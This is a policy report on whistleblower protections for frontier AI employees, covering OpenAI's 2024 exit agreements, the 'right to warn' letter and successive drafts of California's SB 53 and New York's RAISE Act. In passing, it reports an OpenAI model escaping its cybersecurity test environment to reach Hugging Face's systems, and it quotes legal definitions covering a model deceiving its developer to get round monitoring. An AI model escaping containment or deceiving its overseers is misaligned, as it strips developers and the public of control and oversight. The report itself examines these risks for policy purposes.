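# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees in state frontier AI laws

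## OpenAI's exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter and the gap in the law

Whistleblower protections stop employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Since 2024, legislators in several American states have tried to write such protections for people who work at companies building frontier models, the most powerful AI systems of the day. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, added employee protections to the state's Labor Code. New York passed a comparable statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill had a section on employees, but the final version does not.

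The demand for these provisions can be traced to May 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and had threatened to take away their shares if they refused. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology.

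### Some terms

A whistleblower law defines who may report, what they may report and to whom. A report that meets those terms is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not retaliate by dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing the worker for making it. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* for staff (2026) counts reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation as retaliation, but not honest feedback or performance management.

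Whistleblower laws usually protect people who had reasonable cause to believe what they reported at the time, even if they turn out to be wrong. An engineer who warns of a flaw with good reason, for example, is still protected if the flaw later proves harmless.

An internal disclosure goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, a compliance team or the board. An external disclosure goes outside it, most often to a regulator, the police or a legislator. Going to the press is also external, but many laws treat it separately and protect it less. Whether a worker is protected can depend on who receives the disclosure. For example, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, notes a Supreme Court ruling on the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial reform law. The Court held that the Act does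 not shield people from retaliation if they reported only inside the company and never to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is probably weaker evidence about which route is riskier than it seems, since most people who report anything tell their employer first.

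A nondisclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal an organisation's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise the organisation, even if the criticism relies only on public information. For example, a former employee who publicly said that a company's published safety report looks thin might breach a non-disparagement agreement, but not a nondisclosure agreement.

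### How the exit papers worked

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (Piper, 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the vested equity they had earned at the company.

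OpenAI granted employees equity, a stake in the company, in "units" that vested on a schedule as they worked. People in the technology industry treat vested equity as pay already received. At OpenAI it was often the larger part of what a person earned and could be worth millions of dollars. Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies don't commonly put vested equity at risk to get one signed. A California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted called the threat "egregious and unusual".

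On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second article, which used leaked company documents to describe the process in more detail. According to a separation letter, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. But in two cases the termination papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

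After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units from its later papers. It told him instead that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets current and former staff sell their holdings. Units in a private company have no open market, so someone excluded from every tender offer may never be able to sell them, however much they are worth on paper. OpenAI could exclude people in this way and still truthfully claim that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

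Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. The secrecy clause helps explain why the arrangement lasted. Anyone who signed could not mention the agreement, so most current employees had no way of learning the terms they would face when they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and whose job included forecasting AI progress, refused to sign the exit agreement. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million by his own account, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald; other reports put it at nearly $2 million. AIWI's case study, *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, quotes the comment of 11 May in which he disclosed his refusal on LessWrong,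 an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, and that he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

He was still not entirely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, but he avoided taking on an additional duty when he left. He also seems to have kept the money, though he had no assurance of that when he made the choice. After the press coverage, OpenAI confirmed that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed.

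### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it left in place

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled current or former employees' vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. Asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality". The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he had not known about it.

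The documents that Vox obtained cast doubt on that account, though they do not settle whether it is true. Kwon signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the holding company broad discretion to cancel units and to decide who could sell. Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he had read every clause. Vox asked OpenAI about the apparent contradiction and got no direct answer.

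OpenAI went further in its retreat on 22 and 23 May. It announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and it wrote to former employees to release them from the old ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. It did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the person.

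Confidentiality obligations from the start of employment continued. As of Piper's second article, OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers; a spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that the company did not expect this to change. It is hard to tell how many people the release reached. AIWI counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed the exit agreements. Shortly after the coverage, the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few confirmations there were. Silence proves little, since former employees may be silent because they are still bound or because they have nothing to say about OpenAI.

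Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the law had not changed either. OpenAI's promise bound only OpenAI, and nothing prevented another AI company from proposing equally broad terms. They think a court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a real whistleblower. But the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the company would probably lose.

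### The letter of 4 June 2024

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group without charge. Its open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had 13 signatories, seven of whom gave their names. Of these, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, four as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

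Their argument starts from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and in 2024 they had only weak duties to share any of it with governments. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

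1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. The company will set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may voice these concerns to the public as well as to those three bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
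4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last one is the most radical. The signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, but accepted that employees should use that process first once it did.

### Dangerous and lawful

The letter based its requests on the claim that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. This was right for most of the employees concerned, because they worked in California, where the general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports of violations of law. New York's equivalent, Labor Law section 740, also covers some reports of danger to the public. Federal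 protections for private-sector employees are tied to particular industries or particular kinds of wrongdoing.

Bullock and Arnold give an example of how an employee could be left unprotected. A company trains a new model that outperforms its competitors' models. A routine internal evaluation finds that a user could, with modest effort, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

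Under the law of mid-2025, the employee's chance of winning a lawsuit depended on whether the company had broken a law, and nobody could say with confidence that it had. No statute then set a safety standard that a model had to meet before release. Bullock and Arnold concede that after a disaster an inventive prosecutor might win a conviction on some broad criminal charge, but that possibility offers little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to email an agency.

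The example would be stronger without the false public statements, which a lawyer might challenge as fraud or consumer deception. If the company released the model and said nothing about the tests, the danger would be the same, but the employee would have less illegal conduct to point to.

A statute would close the gap if it protected reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. Some workers already have this protection. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety without naming a broken law, and railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Such a law is difficult to limit, because what counts as danger is much more open to a worker's interpretation than what counts as illegal. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without penalty.

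The problem remains at the federal level. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider a real event in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Koch is one of AIWI's leaders, so this account comes from people campaigning for new legislation, but their description of the federal patchwork matches Bullock and Arnold's.

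### The complaint and the letters from Congress

The exit agreements did conflict with one existing rule, the SEC's ban on companies impeding people who want to contact it about possible securities violations. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, which became public on 13 July, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported allegations that OpenAI's agreements had prohibited employees from speaking to the SEC about securities violations and had made them waive any right to the rewards the agency pays for useful tips. The whistleblowers also alleged that staff had needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

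The complaint made clever use of existing law, but it could not have delivered what the June letter asked for. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, and a model that might help someone build a weapon is not in itself a securities matter. AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC in response to the complaint.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators, four Democrats and an independent led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other terms it could use to penalise critics, such as by excluding them from tender offers. Kwon answered on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his pledge that the company would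 not enforce non-disparagement agreements, again except mutual ones.

The next day, Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, wrote to request copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and a Washington Post story in the Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), reported that OpenAI had not yet provided them. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Altman said in a statement the same day that OpenAI had voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity and had never used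 them.

On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) asked OpenAI how many reports its new anonymous hotline had received, how many of those had reached the board, and whether anyone had faced retaliation for making one. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which now promised freedom to report, or an employee's signed contract would govern if the two conflicted.

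On 17 September William Saunders, who had signed the letter and spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he described long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Only insiders can see poor security of this sort, and it may not obviously break any law. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in government for insiders and legal protection for employees who use it. He attached the June letter as an appendix.

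In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers from AI. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The whistleblower bill had not become law by August 2026, so the states had no federal model to copy.

### What the companies offered instead

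OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to the June letter by saying that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also pointed to its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which opened a couple of months before the letter. Google did not respond to requests for comment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones.

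OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer had done so. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed employees to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The revision of 12 January 2026 is thirteen pages long and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, which the compliance team reviews and which may be escalated to a board committee. It says staff may report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and it mentions California's new law and the state attorney general's hotline by name.

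The policy grants most of the June letter's first request and much of its second. OpenAI states that it cannot trace anonymous reports made through the hotline, but the policy does not include the independent organisation that the letter asked for. The policy does not grant the fourth request, and it lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. On the page introducing the revision, OpenAI (2026) notes that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. An employee who believes that the review of a safety concern has failed may go to a government body but has no promise of protection for going public.

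Other companies have published less. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI and Anthropic said they had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic did give the institute some details about who is protected, how it keeps reports confidential and what happens with external reports, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety commitments. The institute's index also scored companies on whether they had stated that their contracts cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 points out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies none.

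AIWI, which considers OpenAI's policy the best of those published, points out that internal policies do not normally create rights that a court will enforce. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Standard contracts preserve that power regardless of what is in the handbook, which the company can also rewrite. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

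### From requests to a statute

All four requests in the June letter were addressed to companies, and some of them turn into law much more easily than others.

The letter's first principle is the easiest to put into law. A legislature can void a contract term and forbid employers to retaliate through someone's equity, and those rules would bind every company, including those that have promised nothing. The second principle needs more work. A state can require companies to run an anonymous channel, but somebody has to decide which regulator receives the reports and whether its staff can understand them. The letter's "appropriate independent organization" would also need a name, a budget and confidentiality rules.

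A statute cannot command the culture of open criticism at the core of the third request. The nearest legal equivalent is to ban rules that stop people from speaking and require employers to tell employees their rights. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, recommends roughly this. The first item on its list of what a good law should contain would prohibit employers from adopting policies that prevent disclosures to the government about significant risks to public welfare, illegal conduct or broken public commitments. The signatories had also wanted to speak to the public, which this item does not cover.

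The fourth request is the hardest to legislate. A company can decide not to pursue a former employee who takes confidential information to a newspaper, because the information and the legal claim both belong to the company. A legislature would have to define when the other processes have "failed" and who judges that, and take away the company's means of protecting information that might be worth billions to a rival. Grassley's bill does not attempt this. It covers reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials, and Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media or watchdog groups would probably go unprotected.

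## What the state bills said about employees, draft by draft

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, put employee protections into two California bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. The protections were expanded, then narrowed, before becoming law. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which originally included a section on employees. That section was removed three days before the legislature voted.

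| Version | Who had protection | What they could report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Employees | Failure to comply with the bill; an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model, even if the employer was breaking no law | Attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Lawsuit by the attorney general |
| SB 53, March 2025 | All employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Risk of over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; false statements about managing that risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, colleagues able to investigate | Employee's own lawsuit, legal fees, court orders |
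| SB 53, July 2025 | As in March, plus board members who work on risk | A similar risk, with the casualty figure cut to 50; breaches of the bill's transparency rules | As in March, plus the employee's superiors | As in March |
| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | Only employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents | "Specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from such a risk; breaches of the transparency rules | As in July, but colleagues must be in the protected group too | As in March |
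| RAISE Act, March 2025 | All employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Unreasonable or substantial risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The developer or the attorney general | Court orders; up to $10,000 per employee |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 (passed) | Nobody | No provision | No provision | None |
| RAISE Act, 2026 replacement | Nobody | Any member of the public may report a safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None |

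### SB 1047

SB 1047 was mostly about safety duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. These developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning roughly mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale.

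The employee section was a small part of California's SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the successor bill for a hearing on 16 July, employees could have reported noncompliance to either the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. Section 22607 of SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law.

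SB 1047 would therefore have closed much of the gap between dangerous and illegal conduct that the "right to warn" letter criticized. Even the right to report noncompliance would have covered the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, because the bill made such a release unlawful. SB 53 at first imposed no safety duties, so its employee section had to base its protections mainly on the danger itself.

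Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards to even their most basic uses. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to report on how the state should regulate frontier models.

### SB 53 in the spring of 2025

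Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a placeholder and gave it real content at the end of February. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *The RAISE Act* that he had brought back two of the "less controversial provisions" of SB 1047. These were the employee protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. MultiState expected him to add safety rules once Newsom's experts had reported.

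In the version of 27 March, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applied to any developer that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing power. Its central term was "critical risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

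- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack
- conduct by the model, with little human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities posed a critical risk or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed one. The employee could report this to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

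The SB 53 draft protected corporate officers and everyone on the payroll, whatever their job. It protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers only if they worked on assessing, managing or addressing risk. This part was poorly drafted. It referred to "covered models", a term from SB 1047 that SB 53 never defined. It also described a contractor as a firm and its managing officer, along with any supervisors whom the Labor Commissioner had found personally responsible for wilfully violating the chapter. That looks like a list of people to punish, copied from another statute. A freelance tester working alone would have had trouble fitting the description.

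Under the draft, an employee could sue, recover legal fees and ask for a temporary court order while the case was pending. When deciding whether to grant that order, the judge had to consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from reporting. If the employee showed that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The draft set no fine for retaliation.

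The draft also required developers to tell employees about their rights and run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who made a report would get monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors would see the reports every quarter, except for any who were accused in a report. This met part of the second request in the June 2024 letter. The draft provided no independent organisation to receive reports, and employees would reach regulators through the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

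The March text did less about contracts than its supporters seem to have wanted. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, quotes a letter in which they and their allies warned that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop employees from taking a safety concern to the government. But the draft prohibited only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented disclosure, and the OpenAI exit papers were contracts. An employee's lawyer could have argued that a standard contract offered to everyone who leaves is a policy, but the company could have disputed that.

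None of this was controversial at the time. One Senate committee approved the bill 13 to 0, the Senate Judiciary Committee then received no timely opposition to it, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0.

### The July version

Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025. They observed that a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, at clear risk to the public, without breaking any existing law. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting reports of a wider range of conduct than lawbreaking.

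Wiener's amendments of 8 July turned SB 53 into a general transparency bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model and tell the attorney general about "critical safety incidents". At this stage, these included any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned in training) and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

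The July text replaced the March wording on false statements with any violation of the new transparency rules, which gave employees more to report. The rules still prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (the bill's new term for "critical risk"). This was probably the most useful change for employees. Someone who knew that the company had concealed an incident, or had published a protocol it did not follow, could report that without having to judge whether 100 people might die. A missing report is also much easier to prove than the risk of a catastrophe.

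The amendments fixed the two weaknesses in the March text. Developers could no longer "enter into" a contract that prevented a protected disclosure, and a separate clause prohibited contracts that blocked reports under Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. A list replaced the muddled definition of a contractor. It covered independent contractors, freelance workers, people supplied by a labour agency and board members, if they worked on catastrophic risk. Employees could now also report to anyone with authority over them, including a manager.

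Another new clause covered outside organisations, such as a firm hired to test a model for dangerous abilities. The developer could not use a contract to stop the firm or its staff from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause did not mention retaliation, so a developer might have been free to drop a testing firm that had made an unwelcome report, unless a court treated the firm as a contractor under the main provision.

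At the hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill further with Wiener's agreement and passed it 10 to 0. The committee lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. The attorney general would publish an annual summary of employees' reports with names and companies removed, and the reports themselves would be exempt from public records requests. The committee also limited the whole bill, including the employee provisions, to developers with annual revenue above $100 million.

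This was the widest protection that any draft of SB 53 offered.

### The September amendments

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen changes since July and describes them as a response to "opposition concerns". They include removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The only item on employees is the removal of contractors. The committee's staff wrote that this would leave auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, with no protection if they came from outside the company.

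Two other changes probably mattered more, and the list covers them only in a general line about narrower definitions.

First, the bill now protected a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. From March until September, similar wording had applied only to contractors and advisers, who had to work on risk to be protected, while regular employees were protected whatever their job. The September text stopped protecting contractors and advisers and applied the job test to regular employees. The test also became stricter, because "responsible for" is harder to satisfy than the earlier "involved with".

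Suppose three people at a frontier company see the same alarming test result: a contractor who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, a staff engineer who maintains the training hardware, and a staff member who evaluates models for dangerous abilities. The July text protected all three if they reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. The September text clearly protects only the evaluator. The engineer would have to argue that maintaining the hardware includes responsibility for safety incidents.

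The amendments also narrowed the definition of "critical safety incident," on which the job test depends. Theft of a model's weights now counted only if it led to death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counted only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A security engineer who guards the weights was plainly working on critical safety incidents under the July definition, and can still argue this under the September definition, but has to connect the theft of weights to death or bodily injury.

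The second change narrowed what an employee could report. In July, the developer's activities only had to pose a catastrophic risk. From September, they had to present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The added words resemble the standard that already protects federal employees. They also seem to exclude purely financial disasters. The definition of catastrophic risk still includes $1 billion in property damage with no casualties, but a model whose only risk was emptying bank accounts would be hard to describe as a danger to health or safety.

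The September text narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk in most respects. The harm now had to arise from a single incident, where the July text had also accepted a "scheme, or course of conduct". The model also had to carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, whereas in July its capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" had been enough. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a user gets a model to attack critical infrastructure, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. That would have been too little damage for any draft of SB 53, unless the attacks also killed or injured enough people. The September wording also raises the question of whether the user's part in the attack counts as human oversight.

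Reports of broken transparency rules remained protected, but the rules were weaker. They now excused a false statement if the company had made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, an exception the March draft did not have. An employee who reports a misleading safety claim therefore needs some reason to think that the claim was unreasonable or made in bad faith.

The list of recipients also narrowed slightly. A colleague with power to investigate now had to be a covered employee too, so a company lawyer who investigates complaints but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify, unless the lawyer also has authority over the person reporting.

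One change, however, widened coverage. The ban on retaliation now applied to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. It therefore covered employees of well-funded start-ups with few sales, whom the committee's July amendments had excluded, if they met the new job test. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, had to run the anonymous internal channel.

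Even after the bill was narrowed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry. Anthropic supported the bill, partly for its "clear whistleblower protections." Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### New York's original section 1422

Bores introduced his bill on 5 March 2025, a few days after Wiener added substantive text to SB 53. MultiState described Bores's bill as inspired by SB 1047, and unlike SB 53 then, it contained a full set of safety duties. Section 1422 of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was headed "Protections, rights and obligations of employees".

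Under Section 1422, a large developer could not stop an employee from disclosing information about serious risk or retaliate against one who did. The section also applied to the developer's contractors and subcontractors as employers. Employees were protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the employer was complying with the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting criminally with limited human intervention.

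In some ways this draft protected employees more than California's draft of the same month. It covered employees who only threatened to make a disclosure, so a company could not fire someone for saying they would go to the attorney general. Its definition of an employee included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, without the confusion in the California text.

Section 1422 was narrower in other ways. It protected reports to the developer or the attorney general, but not to a federal agency. It covered reports of a risk of critical harm, but did not separately protect a report that the developer had skipped an audit or concealed an incident. Developers had to post a notice of employees' rights in "well-lighted places" but did not have to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

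An employee could ask a court for an order against the employer. The attorney general could also sue for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which would go to the employee who suffered the retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported these terms in May and noted that the bill never used the word "whistleblower".

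The $10,000 penalty was tiny for companies like OpenAI. By comparison, a first breach of the safety duties could cost a large developer up to 5% of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. Large developers were defined as those that had spent over $100 million, so the maximum penalty was at least $5 million. A $10,000 payment would not have meant much to someone like Kokotajlo either, who had risked about $1.7 million of equity. Employees could hope for more from the court order, or from a claim under other laws, which section 1422 left intact.

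### The print that dropped it

The New York legislature reprints an amended bill with a new letter after its number. Plural Policy, which tracks state bills, dates print A of the Assembly bill to 16 May and print B to 9 June. The Senate version, which Gounardes introduced on 27 March, reached print A on 3 June and print B on 9 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Both chambers passed the Senate's print B on 12 June.

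Print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has no employee section. Section 1422 now covers violations, and the $10,000 penalty and the requirement for annual independent audits are gone. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* counted the employee protections and audits as two of the bill's four main requirements. The other two, safety plans and incident reports, remained. A new clause says the article does not give private individuals a right to sue.

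Print A almost certainly still contained the employee section. In its July analysis of California's SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared that bill with New York's RAISE Act and linked to print A. The committee described a New York bill with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, independent audits, and penalties of $10,000 for violating the whistleblower provisions. The March text set fines as a percentage of computing costs, and print B has the dollar fines but neither the audits nor the whistleblower penalties, so the description fits only a version between the two. The sponsors therefore seem to have removed the employee section on 9 June, three days before the vote.

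The legislative record gives no reason. The entries for that day state only that the bill was amended and sent back to committee.

The California comparison also wrongly said that New York's RAISE Act had passed both houses with protections for employees and contractors. The version that passed had none. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the mistake to California's legislators in September, in the week of their final decision on SB 53 and just after the bill had lost its protections for contractors.

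### The replacement text, S8828

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, as Gounardes announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She signed print B of the bill. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second one to change it, known as a chapter amendment. The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, S8828, was enacted in March 2026. It repealed the whole of the original article and replaced it with a new one.

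The new article in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, none of which protects employees. Section 1423, "Loss of equity", provides that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property in deciding whether a risk is catastrophic. The heading could mislead readers who remember the OpenAI dispute, but the section does not concern employees' shares.

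Section 1422 now requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to set up a way for frontier developers, or any member of the public, to report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Employees can use this route as members of the public.

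It is a poor substitute for the earlier section with the same number. The article does not prohibit an employer from firing the person who made the report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for failures such as not publishing a required document, making a false statement or not reporting an incident. Retaliation is not among them, and the article again rules out private lawsuits. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, which gives the sender some privacy, but the article does not guarantee anonymity.

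The route is also designed for events that have already happened. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An employee who has seen a bad test result and fears what will happen after release has no incident to report, unless the model deceived its developer in that way outside a test designed to provoke deception. The original section 1422 covered such an employee.

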